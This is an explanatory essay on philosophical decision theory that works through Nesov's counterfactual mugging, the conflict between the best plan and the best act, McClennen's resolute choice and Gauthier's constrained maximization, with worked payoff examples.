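# Counterfactual mugging, binding and resolute choice in philosophical decision theory

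## Counterfactual mugging: when the best plan and the best act disagree

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose under uncertainty. Someone who has lost a coin toss must decide whether to hand over money for the sake of a prize she would have won if the coin had landed the other way. Being ready to pay is worth a good deal to her before the toss because it could win her the prize, but paying afterwards gains her nothing.

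The thought experiment dates from 2009, but philosophers had already argued for decades about conflicts between the best earlier plan and the best present act. Edward McClennen defended carrying out the plan. David Gauthier asked which commitments a rational person keeps. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne studied what agents gain if they can commit themselves irrevocably, and Christopher Meacham replied to them with his own decision rule. None of them discusses the mugging in those works, so any verdict on it drawn from their views is an inference.

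### Nesov's problem

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagined a being called Omega that never lies and reliably predicts what people would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks an agent for $100. On heads, it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Omega now appears, explains this, and tells her that the coin fell tails. Should she pay?

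A choice point is a moment at which the agent must act, given what she has learned by then. A plan, or policy, is a rule she settles in advance for what to do at each choice point she may reach. Her credence in something is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If money stands in for value, the two plans open to her compare as follows.

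| Plan | If heads | If tails | Expected utility before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once she knows the coin fell tails, only the tails column affects what she will get. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Nesov accepted both calculations, and the puzzle is which one should guide her.

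Omega need not be infallible. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability r, whichever plan she has. Before the toss, the plan to pay is worth 5,000r − 50 and the plan to refuse is worth 5,000(1 − r), so paying is the better plan whenever r is above 0.505, which is barely better than chance.

Nesov also ruled out some easy reasons to pay. She will never meet Omega again, so she cannot pay to build a reputation. Nothing else in reality will change because she pays, so she cannot be a simulation whose answer wins the prize for somebody else. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, so another version of her might collect the $10,000. To rule this out, Nesov stipulated that the coin falls the same way in nearly all the branches.

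### Why both standard theories refuse

Decision theorists disagree about how an act should enter the calculation of expected utility. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the formula in a way that leaves room for either side:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

The sum runs over the ways w that the world might be, and u(w) is the utility of w. The expression cr(w : a) is a placeholder. An evidential decision theorist replaces it with her credence in w conditional on her doing a, so she chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will go. A causal decision theorist replaces it with her credence that w would come about if she did a, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence, so she chooses the act whose effects she expects to be best.

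Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take it along with a second box that always holds $1,000. A predictor that is, say, 99 percent reliable has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. The evidential theorist calculates an expected value of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The causal theorist replies that the million is already there or already missing, and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way.

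In the mugging, the evidential and causal theorists agree that they should not pay. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential theorist took one box because her act was evidence about something she did not yet know that affected her winnings. Here she knows the coin landed tails, so her credence in heads is 0, even conditional on her paying. Paying may well be evidence that Omega would have rewarded her on heads, but she is certain not to receive that reward. The causal theorist refuses because paying cannot change how the coin landed. Both are therefore comparing −$100 with $0.

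Meacham discusses a similar convergence in Allan Gibbard and William Harper's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. Causal and evidential theorists alike take both boxes after seeing what is inside. The predictor foresees this, so they usually find only the $1,000.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) argues that an agent who wants to act as she would ideally have committed herself to act must both select a decision rule instead of a single decision and stop conditioning on what she has observed. The mugging shows why a theory needs both changes to recommend paying. If she evaluates the rule "pay on tails" but still conditions on the coin having fallen tails, the rule is worth −$100. If she goes back to even odds but considers only what the act of paying would cause, paying costs her $50 on average and has no effect on the prize.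 Updateless decision theory is a family of proposals that make both changes.

### Why plans and acts usually agree

In most decisions, the best plan and the best act are the same. Suppose that Omega paid the $10,000 on heads unconditionally and still asked for $100 on tails. Planning to pay would still be worth $4,950, but planning to refuse would now be worth $5,000. Refusing would then be both the best plan and the best act after tails.

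This holds for any decision whose branches are separate. If branch i has probability pᵢ, and uᵢ is the value of what the agent does there, then

value of plan = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Each act affects only one term of the total, so the plan with the highest total must contain the best act in every branch that has some chance of occurring. She can find this plan by what decision theorists call folding back, which means working out each branch by itself, starting at the last choice point and moving back to the first.

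In the mugging there is only one act to choose, x, her response on tails, and it appears twice:

value of plan = 0.5 × H(x) + 0.5 × T(x)

H is the agent's payoff if the coin lands heads, and T is her payoff if it lands tails. If she pays on tails, H is 10,000 and T is −100; if she refuses, both are 0. Once the coin has landed tails, she considers only T, so her best act is to refuse, which makes H zero. Redrawing the problem with Omega's prediction as a chance event at the start does not help. The payoffs then depend only on the path she takes through the decision tree, but the probability that Omega expects payment depends on her plan, so her expected payoff still cannot be divided into parts that she can maximize separately.

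Two principles that normally go together conflict here. One is dynamic consistency, which means that at each later choice point an agent still prefers what their best earlier plan prescribes there. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) quotes McClennen's phrase for it, "consistency between planned choice and actual choice". *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) gives a stricter definition for decision trees, diagrams that fork at every choice and every chance event. If we take the plans that are optimal at the start and keep only the parts beyond some later point, those parts must be exactly the options that are optimal at that point.

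Separability is the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen from that point on. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (2013) formulates it as the requirement that an agent's choices in a subtree (the part of a decision tree beyond a given point) depend only on data relevant to that subtree. An agent who gives up separability can no longer solve her problem by folding back.

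Once the coin lands tails, the heads outcomes are no longer possible, so an agent who respects separability refuses to pay. But before the toss, the plan with the highest expected utility was to pay on tails. An agent facing Omega therefore cannot rank plans by their expected utility before the toss, respect separability after it, and also be dynamically consistent.

This is awkward for expected utility theory, because dynamic consistency was one of the arguments in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the economist Peter Hammond's result that only agents whose preferences have an expected-utility structure can always plan to follow whichever path through a decision tree looked best at the outset. McClennen and others were therefore mostly defending people who depart from expected utility, in particular from its independence axiom, roughly the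 requirement that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed with the same third gamble. The mugging puts an orthodox expected-utility maximiser in the same difficulty. It does not refute Hammond's result, because in an ordinary decision tree the path an agent takes fixes her outcome, whereas what Omega pays on the heads path depends on what she would do on a path she never took.

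The best plan and the best act can disagree even when the predictor has no magical powers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents a card game as equivalent to the mugging, and in this game the predictor is an opponent who needs only a good understanding of the player's habits. Alice receives a High or Low card at random and may show it. Her opponent, who knows how she plays, then estimates the probability that her card is High, and she loses the square of that estimate in dollars. If her card is Low, she does best to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, her opponent can infer that any hidden card is High, so she loses a dollar whenever she has one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, the estimate stays at one half and she loses 25 cents each time. The better plan therefore requires her to hide a Low card even though showing it would save her money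 at that point.

### Learning without a change of values

The best-known story about distrusting one's later choices is Homer's tale of Ulysses and the Sirens. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens sing and then sail home. He foresees that the song will make him want to stay on their island forever, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. He is protecting what he values now from a later self who will value something else.

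The person who refuses Omega wants money exactly as much after the toss as she did before it. She has not forgotten anything or made a mistake. She has learned from an honest source how a fair coin fell, and has adjusted her credences correctly. This makes her unlike the agents in Meacham's examples who have good reason to distrust their future choices, such as someone who will forget how a coin landed before she can bet on it, or an alcoholic who expects to give in if he goes to the bar.

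Wolfgang Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* limits its versions of the consistency principle to agents with stable basic desires and to sequences in which no relevant information arrives between the choice points. The mugging lies outside that limit, so one could accept the restricted principles without being committed to paying. But the arrival of information cannot fully explain why the agent would abandon the plan to pay. Someone who plans to take an umbrella if it rains does not drop the plan on discovering that it is raining, because the plan already allowed for rain. "Pay if the coin falls tails" also allowed for tails. That plan loses its appeal after tails because its benefit lay in the heads branch, which the news has eliminated.

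### Three versions of the problem

How strong the case for paying is may depend on what happened before the toss. It helps to separate three versions.

In the *binding version*, Omega explains the deal beforehand and the agent has a device that binds her, making her future course of action irrevocable. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, compares this to turning one's future self into an automaton that executes the plan. Nesov's own example was milder, a contract with a third party under which she forfeits $1,000 if she refuses Omega. She can still choose, but only between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so she pays on either standard theory.

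Whether a causal decision theorist would use the device depends on whether Omega's prediction responds to it. If Omega makes its prediction after she binds herself, and because she has done so, then binding causes the prize on heads and is worth $4,950. Suppose instead that Omega made its prediction before she was born. Meacham uses this timing in Newcomb's problem, where a causal theorist who can bind herself still takes both boxes. In the mugging, let q be her credence that Omega predicted payment. Binding herself to pay is worth 5,000q − 50, and staying free to refuse is worth 5,000q. Binding lowers her expected payoff by $50 whatever q is, so she doesn't use the device. An evidential theorist binds herself in both cases, because binding is excellent evidence that Omega predicted payment. Causal and evidential theorists can therefore disagree about the $4,950 figure, which assumes that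 the prediction matches the policy. A causal theorist grants this only where her policy helps to cause the prediction.

In the *planning version* she also hears of the deal in advance, and Omega's prediction can depend on what she is like, but she has no device or contract to bind her. She can make up her mind, but she will be free to change it after tails. The standard advice is to be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a sophisticated chooser, who predicts her own later choices and does not rely on a plan she will not carry out. If she is an orthodox expected-utility maximiser, she foresees that she will refuse to pay on tails. Omega foresees this too, so she expects to get nothing either way. She would pay any fee below $4,950 for a binding device that Omega could detect. McClennen's resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan because one adopted it, would give her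 the same benefit without the fee, if a rational person can choose that way.

The *surprise version* is Nesov's original. The agent first hears of Omega after the coin has landed, so she has made no contract and no plan. One can argue for paying only from what she would have planned if she had known, and that depends on how much we suppose she would have known. One commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second honest being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two and assigns probability p to meeting No-mega. A policy of paying Omega then has an expected value of $4,950(1 − p), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about one third.

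Another participant replied that the agent need not adopt a policy of paying anyone who asks. She can adopt one for exactly the situation Nesov described, where Omega is certainly there. This is a fair answer to No-mega, but Nesov's situation also includes the fact that the coin fell tails, and a policy of paying is worth −$100 to a planner who knows that. To arrive at $4,950, the imagined planner must know about Omega but not yet about the coin, though the real agent learned both at the same moment.

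## Standing by a plan you adopted: McClennen's resolute choice

In the planning version of the mugging, the agent can adopt the plan to pay, but she will be free to drop it if the coin lands tails. Edward McClennen argued that a rational person can carry out such a plan. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he compared three ways of choosing over time. A myopic chooser takes whatever looks best at each choice point. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and picks the best plan among those she will actually follow. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even when she would otherwise prefer something else.

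### One gamble, three choosers

McClennen compared the three on a variant of the Allais paradox from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which many people's preferences violate the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, because she does not want to risk ending up with nothing. She also prefers a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400, because she will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger sum.

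An expected-utility maximiser cannot have both preferences. If $0 has a utility of zero, the first preference means that

u(2,400) > 33/34 × u(2,500)

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500)

which is the opposite of her second preference.

Lotito sets out McClennen's two-stage version in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. The agent first picks one of two routes. The first gives her a 34 percent chance of reaching a second choice point, where she can take a sure $2,400 or gamble on a 33/34 chance of $2,500. If she doesn't reach it, she receives nothing. Planning to gamble therefore gives her a 33 percent chance of $2,500 overall (0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33). The second route involves no further choice and gives her a 34 percent chance of $2,401, and otherwise $1. She likes this less than the 33 percent chance of $2,500, but it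 pays a dollar more in every outcome than taking the first route and then the sure $2,400.

| Chooser | At the start | At the second choice point | What she gets, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Takes the first route, planning to gamble | Takes the $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the second route | Never gets there | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Takes the first route, planning to gamble | Gambles | 33% chance of $2,500 |

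The myopic chooser does worst. The sophisticated chooser avoids that mistake, but only by settling for her second-best prospect. She would pay at least a small fee for a device that forced her to gamble at the second choice point, whereas the resolute chooser gets the same gamble without paying.

McClennen explained the differences using three conditions on rational choice: dynamic consistency, separability, and what he called normal-form/extensive-form coincidence. The last requires an agent to judge a plan the same way whether she carries it out step by step or settles every step with a single choice at the outset. Nobody with the preferences above can satisfy all three. The myopic chooser violates dynamic consistency. The sophisticated chooser violates the coincidence condition, because she would pick the gamble if one choice settled everything but avoids it when she has to choose in stages.

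The resolute chooser violates separability. At the second choice point, she still takes account of the 66 percent chance of getting nothing, although she has already escaped it. If someone had offered her the same two options without the earlier gamble, she would have taken the $2,400. Similarly, a resolute agent who planned to pay Omega would not give $100 to a stranger who simply asked for it.

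### The practical case for being resolute

As Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, McClennen accepted a principle as a requirement of rationality only if violating it would make an agent less effective at pursuing her objectives. Hammond had argued that people who violate independence can end up following a plan that is worse, by their own preferences, than another they could have followed. McClennen replied that this happens only if they also respect separability. A resolute chooser can violate independence without doing worse by her own preferences, so he concluded that separability was the principle to give up.

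McClennen also pointed out that binding, which he called precommitment, uses up money or effort. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, discusses his 1997 article on this, "Pragmatic Rationality and Rules". A dieter who cannot trust herself may pay to join a diet club, or go to some trouble to keep food out of reach. Both when she makes the plan and when she has to follow it, she would prefer to keep to the diet without spending that money or effort.

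McClennen also argued that if we accept separability, adopting a plan settles nothing. Suppose someone is indifferent between two options and tosses a coin to decide, and it comes up heads, which means she should take the first. The decision to go by the coin is now in the past and the options are still equally good, so she might as well toss again. This example is less damaging to separability than it may seem, because separability allows her to toss again but doesn't require it, and she loses nothing by taking the first option. The hard cases are those in which someone would lose something by keeping to the plan.

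In the planning version of the mugging, the practical case favours paying, since a resolute agent can expect to gain $4,950 and a sophisticated agent can expect to gain nothing.

There is some evidence that people can choose resolutely. In an experiment reported by the economist Hey, subjects made two successive decisions about allocating a sum of money, with a random event in between. Most behaved resolutely, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic. These results cannot establish whether resolute choice is rational, since they only record how people behave.

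In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek questions whether good results could show that resolute choice is rational. He uses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a millionaire offers a person $1 million if she intends today to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make her ill for a day or two. A sophisticated chooser knows that she will have no reason to drink it tomorrow, so she cannot form the intention. A resolute chooser can, and she gets the money. A critic can reply that this only shows that being resolute is beneficial, just as believing everything the Communist Party claimed might have been beneficial in Stalin's Russia. Verbeek concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a way of choosing rational. The same worry applies to the $4,950, because Omega would give the same reward to an agent who was going to pay out of confusion.

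### A plan that both selves can defend

McClennen also gave a narrower defence in the 1997 article, arguing that a plan should govern a later choice when the agent can defend it from the standpoints of both planning and acting. Lotito traces this idea to the 1990 book, where McClennen treated a person as a series of selves with different preferences. These selves can be expected to act resolutely when failing to do so would leave both the earlier and the later self worse off. Jaffray also interprets resolute choice as cooperation between a decision maker's successive selves.

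Piper illustrates this with Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give in. She could have her dentist wire her jaw shut. Piper scores the outcomes as follows, with higher numbers for outcomes Irene likes better.

| | Keep to the diet | Have her jaw wired | Abandon the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene when planning | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene when the time comes | 3 | 1 | 5 |

If Irene could not trust herself to keep to her diet, she would have her jaw wired. Both the earlier and the later Irene like that less than keeping to the diet, so both gain if she is resolute. The later Irene would like abandoning the diet even more, but her earlier self would have had the jaw wired if she had expected that. The weak point in this argument is that the later Irene's jaw is not wired, so she can abandon the diet without suffering the consequence that was supposed to deter her.

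Even McClennen's own gamble passes this test only when compared with some alternatives. If the agent would otherwise have bought a binding device, her earlier and later selves both gain from her being resolute, because they get the same gamble without paying the fee. But suppose she would otherwise have taken the second route, where the same lucky draw would have won her $2,401. At the second choice point she would rather have that sum for certain than gamble, so only her earlier self gains from her being resolute.

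The agent who owes Omega $100 is in a similar position. After tails, she has $100 less if she is resolute than if she had been sophisticated and never expected to pay. If she defends the plan by citing the $10,000 she might have won, she is again judging it from her position before the toss. In the toxin puzzle, by contrast, the later self benefits from the plan, because she has the million dollars when the time comes to drink.

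Verbeek notes that McClennen claimed superiority for resolute choice only where the earlier and later selves agree on what is best. The mugging would meet this condition if the agent would otherwise have bought a binding device for some fee f. After tails she would then have lost $100 + f, so being resolute saves her the fee. But the planning version has no device to buy, so McClennen's narrower defence does not support paying, though Verbeek himself thinks the condition is too restrictive.

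### Does the resolve change what she wants?

Resolute choice also faces a dilemma. Resolving to pay might change the agent's preferences, so that after tails she would rather stick to her plan than keep her $100. In that case she is doing what she most prefers, and either standard theory would tell her to pay. But if she still cares only about money, she is giving up $100 because of an earlier decision that can no longer affect the coin or Omega's prediction.

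McClennen wanted a reason for sticking to plans that would apply even to people who don't value doing so for its own sake. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, gives a desire for consistency a much larger role. She argues that even the core requirements of orthodox decision theory can be justified instrumentally only to agents who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts. If she is right, orthodox theorists also depend on a desire that some people lack.

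McClennen answered that an agent's preferences at a choice point need not match those she would have if she faced the same options afresh. Insisting that they match assumes separability, which is the principle in dispute. A resolute chooser thinks about the whole plan, including what she would lose by being someone who drops her plans, and this reasoning shapes what she prefers when the time comes. Her preference changes because of an argument about her interests, not because she has acquired a taste for consistency. This works well for Irene, who can see at dinner what she has avoided by being resolute. It is less convincing after the coin lands tails, when the agent has gained nothing from her resolve and is about to lose $100 because of it.

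Another response is that a past decision can matter in itself. Sun (2023), in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, argues that resolving to do something gives a person an additional reason to do it, much as promising does. The usual complaint, called the bootstrapping objection, is that people cannot make a foolish act reasonable merely by deciding on it. Sun replies to this objection and uses her account to explain why it can be rational to keep a resolution when temptation has changed one's preferences. The agent facing Omega is not tempted in this sense, but her resolution might still give her some reason to pay. That reason would have to outweigh the loss of $100.

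### Reasons to keep separability

The intuitive appeal of separability does not depend on any theory. Lotito describes an example by Howard Raiffa in which an urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the agent draws an orange ball, she gets some prize. If she draws a white one, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Once she has drawn a white ball, it is hard to see why her choice should depend on the prize she would have got for an orange one. The intuition is a little weaker in the mugging, where the prize on heads depends on what she would do on tails.

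Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that people who violate independence are irrational because they will knowingly accept needless losses. Suppose the agent with McClennen's preferences already has the 33 percent chance of $2,500. Someone offers to exchange it for a version that pays slightly less in every outcome. If she declines and gets through the first stage, she will be offered $2,400 in place of the remaining gamble. She foresees that she would accept, so declining now would give her only a 34 percent chance of $2,400. She likes that less than the slightly worse gamble, so she takes the first exchange. But she could have kept her original gamble by declining both offers.

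A resolute chooser would decline both. Gustafsson's argument therefore depends on separability, which he lists as a premise. He would have the agent give up her preferences, while McClennen would have her give up separability instead. Gustafsson's solution is not available to someone facing Omega, because she already maximises expected utility and so has no violation of independence to correct.

Keeping to the best earlier plan sometimes looks foolish. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, study statistical rules that are optimal before the data arrive but may be hard to defend afterwards. One such rule minimises the worst-case regret, where regret is how far the expected result falls short of the best possible one. Suppose that in a trial 99 of 100 people do well on a new treatment and 550 of 1,000 do well on an old one. The rule compares how far each group's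 successes exceed half its size. The difference is 49 for the new treatment and 50 for the old one, so the rule selects the old one.

Lim and Park show that to justify this after seeing the data, someone would have to be certain that the two success rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points, although the observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error below 2. The rule assumes that a fair coin assigns the treatments, and a coin would almost never produce groups of 1,000 and 100. But in Lim and Park's simulations with 1,000 observations, the rule also rejected treatments that a conventional test favoured, and did so too often to ignore, particularly when success rates were close to 0 or 100 percent.

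They recommend choosing rules as a sophisticated chooser would, rather than a resolute one, by anticipating how one will judge the evidence once it is in. That seems right in this example, because the plan itself is at fault. The minimax rule guards against the worst case without using any prior credences. A statistician who starts with a prior and updates it correctly avoids this problem, since the rule that is best by her prior remains best whatever the data. The agent facing Omega also starts with the right credences and updates them correctly, but she still comes to regret her plan. The trial is a good reason to examine a plan before sticking to it, but it reveals no comparable fault in the plan to pay.

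### A resolve she never made

In the surprise version of the mugging, the agent first hears of Omega after the toss, so she has not resolved anything. If resolute choice requires an actual resolve, it does not apply to her. But in a footnote to the 1990 book, McClennen allowed that what an agent would have resolved, had she considered the matter, might be relevant even if she never did so.

Piper goes further, arguing that resolute choice is justified even when it does not maximise utility, because it preserves a coherent self over time. She concludes that it should also govern choices the agent never planned. Her example is Phoebe, who is deciding whether to drive her sick friend Timothy to the hospital or pay for a limousine. Phoebe has made no plan to drive him, but Piper thinks she should act as if she had, because being his friend committed her to that kind of support. McClennen resisted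 separating resolute choice from its practical benefits.

Phoebe, though, has an earlier commitment to be Timothy's friend. An agent whom Omega surprises may have no commitment that bears on coin tosses and predictors. Paying and refusing may both be consistent with everything the agent has decided, in which case requiring her to be coherent with her past will not determine which she should do.

Letting a hypothetical resolve count would help with one half of the dilemma. The agent never actually made the resolve, so she would no longer be paying because of a past event. But then adopting the plan gives her no further reason to follow it. All that matters is that the plan would have been the best one. This is close to Meacham's rule, which requires no earlier plan.

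## Testing a commitment by its result: Gauthier's constrained maximization

David Gauthier also argued that a rational person can keep a commitment she would gain by breaking, but he came to think that how the commitment turns out matters. He first set out the argument in full in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tries to derive moral rules from self-interest. There he addresses a challenge that Thomas Hobbes attributed to a Fool, who grants that it is reasonable to make agreements but asks why he should keep one when he would gain by breaking it.

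### Dispositions that other people can read

Gauthier's main example was the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two people does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but they both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for her, given what she expects others to do, so she cheats. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when she would gain by cheating. If she expects the other person to cheat, she cheats as well.

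If nobody could tell constrained and straightforward maximisers apart, the straightforward ones would do better, because they could join every agreement and then break it. According to Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Derek Parfit pointed out that an early version of Gauthier's argument implicitly assumed people could see each other's dispositions clearly. Gauthier then assumed only that people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions fairly accurately but not with certainty.

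How accurate the reading must be depends on the payoffs. Suppose that someone who exploits a cooperator gets 1 and her victim gets 0. Two people who cooperate get u″ each, and two who cheat get u′ each, where u″ is the larger and both lie between 0 and 1. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, she mistakes him for someone like herself and he exploits her with probability q. In all other meetings both people cheat. The expected utilities are then

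constrained: r[pu″ + (1 − p)u′] + (1 − r)(1 − q)u′ = u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

straightforward: r[q + (1 − q)u′] + (1 − r)u′ = u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Constraint pays if the upper line is greater than the lower one. Subtracting u′ from both and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives the condition

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

If u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximisers, the right-hand side is 2 + 1, so p must be more than three times q. If only a tenth are, p must be more than eleven times q, because a cooperative person then meets many exploiters and few partners.

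Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines this argument to allow for accidental exploitation, but he doubts that it shows constraint to be a rational choice. The argument fits the case of one person choosing her disposition as she enters a population of people who simply follow rules. When two rational people face each other and both are still deciding, he finds that both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

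This objection matters less in the mugging, because Omega follows a fixed rule and predicts the agent reliably. But the mugging is hardly an agreement for mutual benefit, so constrained maximization does not directly apply. The more general idea behind Gauthier's argument, that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition it was rational to have, could support paying.

### From a useful disposition to a rational act

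Duncan MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the two steps in the 1986 argument. The first is that it is rational to acquire the cooperative disposition because of the utility it brings. The second is that once someone has the disposition, it is rational for her to act on it towards people like herself. The inequality supports only the first step. A critic can accept that step and still think that the acts the disposition leads to are irrational.

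In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) replies to this objection with an example adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's in a fortnight. Both would do better by harvesting together than alone. The neighbour will help her if he expects her to help him in return, and he can tell whether she intends to. But she is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, and she doesn't care about him, so once he has helped her she would only lose by returning the help. If she judges each act by its future consequences, she will not help him. She knows this, so she cannot sincerely assure him that she will, and they each harvest alone.

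The objector, who Gauthier suggests might be Parfit, thinks the farmer should make herself irrational by convincing herself that she will have sufficient reason to return the help. Believing this will get her crops in, but the objector holds that the belief will still be false and that helping her neighbour will still be a mistake.

Gauthier thought the objector's view appeals to people because it treats acts like beliefs. A false belief is still false even if it is useful. The objector assumes a similar standard for acts, so that an act succeeds only if, at the time, it is part of the life that goes best for the agent. Gauthier saw no reason to judge individual acts by this standard. The farmer wants her life to go well, so he judged her way of deliberating by all its effects, including the acts it makes possible. If she deliberates in a way that lets her give sincere assurances, she gets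 her neighbour's help. Deliberating this way is therefore rational, and returning the help is rational because it is what she decides to do when she deliberates this way.

Gauthier conceded that the objector's position is consistent, but argued that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, which he thought unacceptable when an alternative was available. The objector can answer that the farmer loses because of how her neighbour responds to her reasoning, and that people can always lose by being rational if others reward something else.

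In the same paper as his reply, Gauthier limited which commitments a rational person should keep. His reply therefore may not favour paying Omega, even though being the kind of person who pays is worth an expected $4,950 before the toss.

### Better off than with no commitment

Gauthier called an act intentionally compatible with what someone has already done if she could have done all of it while intending that act. A person can buy a plane ticket to Boston while intending to stay at home, so staying at home is compatible with having bought the ticket. But the farmer could not have given her neighbour a sincere assurance while intending to let him down, so letting him down is not compatible with having given it.

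Requiring people always to act compatibly with their commitments would be too strict. Someone might sincerely promise to meet a friend come what may, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If missing the meeting would be only a minor inconvenience to the friend, it is surely rational to break the promise. But it would be too lax to require people to keep only the commitments that were rational to make. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for an object when she should have known that the owner would accept $50. Under this rule, she could take the object and refuse to pay because her offer was a poor one. An owner who knew that she reasoned like this would not deal with her.

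Gauthier's solution was that, when the time comes to act, the agent should compare how well her life will go if she honours her commitment with how well it would have gone if she had never made it. If honouring it leaves her at least as well off, she should honour it. Otherwise she should do whatever is best from that point on. If the object is worth more than $100 to the buyer, she should pay, because she is better off than if she had made no offer.

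The farmer should return her neighbour's help for the same reason, since she would otherwise have harvested alone. Someone facing Kavka's toxin puzzle should drink, since the million dollars more than makes up for a day's illness. Gauthier thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He imagined her strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. She would have good reason to do this if it would convince the donor. He argued that it must then be rational simply to decide to drink, which gets her the same money without the unpleasant night.

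In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects Gauthier's argument that drinking the toxin is rational because intending to drink it was rational. The couch example does not settle whether drinking is rational, because someone strapped to the couch has no choice left to make in the morning.

Threats normally fail Gauthier's test. Two farmers maintain a shared lane, and one announces that he will stop helping, expecting the other to maintain it alone. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair if he stops. She would have to carry out the threat only if it failed, and doing so would leave her without a maintained lane. Had she never made the threat, she would have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers. She should therefore not carry it out, and since she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely make the threat. Gauthier had previously defended the rationality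 of deterrence, including nuclear deterrence, and he acknowledged that this result contradicted his defence.

### A good bet that loses

Gauthier could accept the result about threats, but he noticed that the test also rules out some useful assurances. In another version of the harvest story, chance determines whether the farmer gains from mutual help. The numbers measure how well each person's life goes.

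| What happens | Neighbour | Farmer |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't help her | 9 | 5 |
| He helps, she returns it, and she is lucky (probability 0.8) | 10 | 8 |
| He helps, she returns it, and she is unlucky (probability 0.2) | 10 | 0 |
| He helps and she does not return it | 0 | 10 |

If she gives an assurance and keeps it whatever happens, her expectation is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, compared with 5 if she gives none. The neighbour would reject an offer to help him only if she is lucky, because his expectation would then be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is less than the 9 he gets by not helping her. She therefore needs to commit unconditionally.

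Suppose he helps and she turns out to be unlucky. Returning his help gives her 0, refusing gives her 10, and if she had made no commitment she would have had 5. On Gauthier's earlier view, she should honour her assurance if it was a good bet given what she knew when she gave it. By the 1994 test she should refuse, because 0 is less than 5. But then she cannot sincerely give the unconditional assurance, so the neighbour does not help and she gets 5 instead of an expected 6.4.

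Gauthier defended giving up the earlier view by considering what someone learns when her threat fails. She made the threat because she believed it was her best course of action, and she now knows she was wrong. If she carries it out anyway, she ignores that knowledge. The farmer in the original story learns no such thing when her neighbour helps her, because her assurance has done what she wanted.

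A failed bet may not reveal a mistake in this sense. The unlucky farmer correctly believed that her assurance had the best expected result, and she never believed that it was certain to turn out well. She has since learned that she would have done better without it. Gauthier thought this was enough, because the farmer's aim is for her life to go well, and honouring a losing bet now does nothing for that aim.

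### Applying the test to Omega

The mugging closely resembles the farmer's unlucky assurance. In the planning version, on Gauthier's earlier view, an agent who has decided to pay should do so after tails, because the plan was a good bet. By the 1994 test she should refuse, since paying leaves her with $100 less than if she had never committed. She can foresee this, so she cannot sincerely plan to pay, and she does not get the prize if the coin lands heads.

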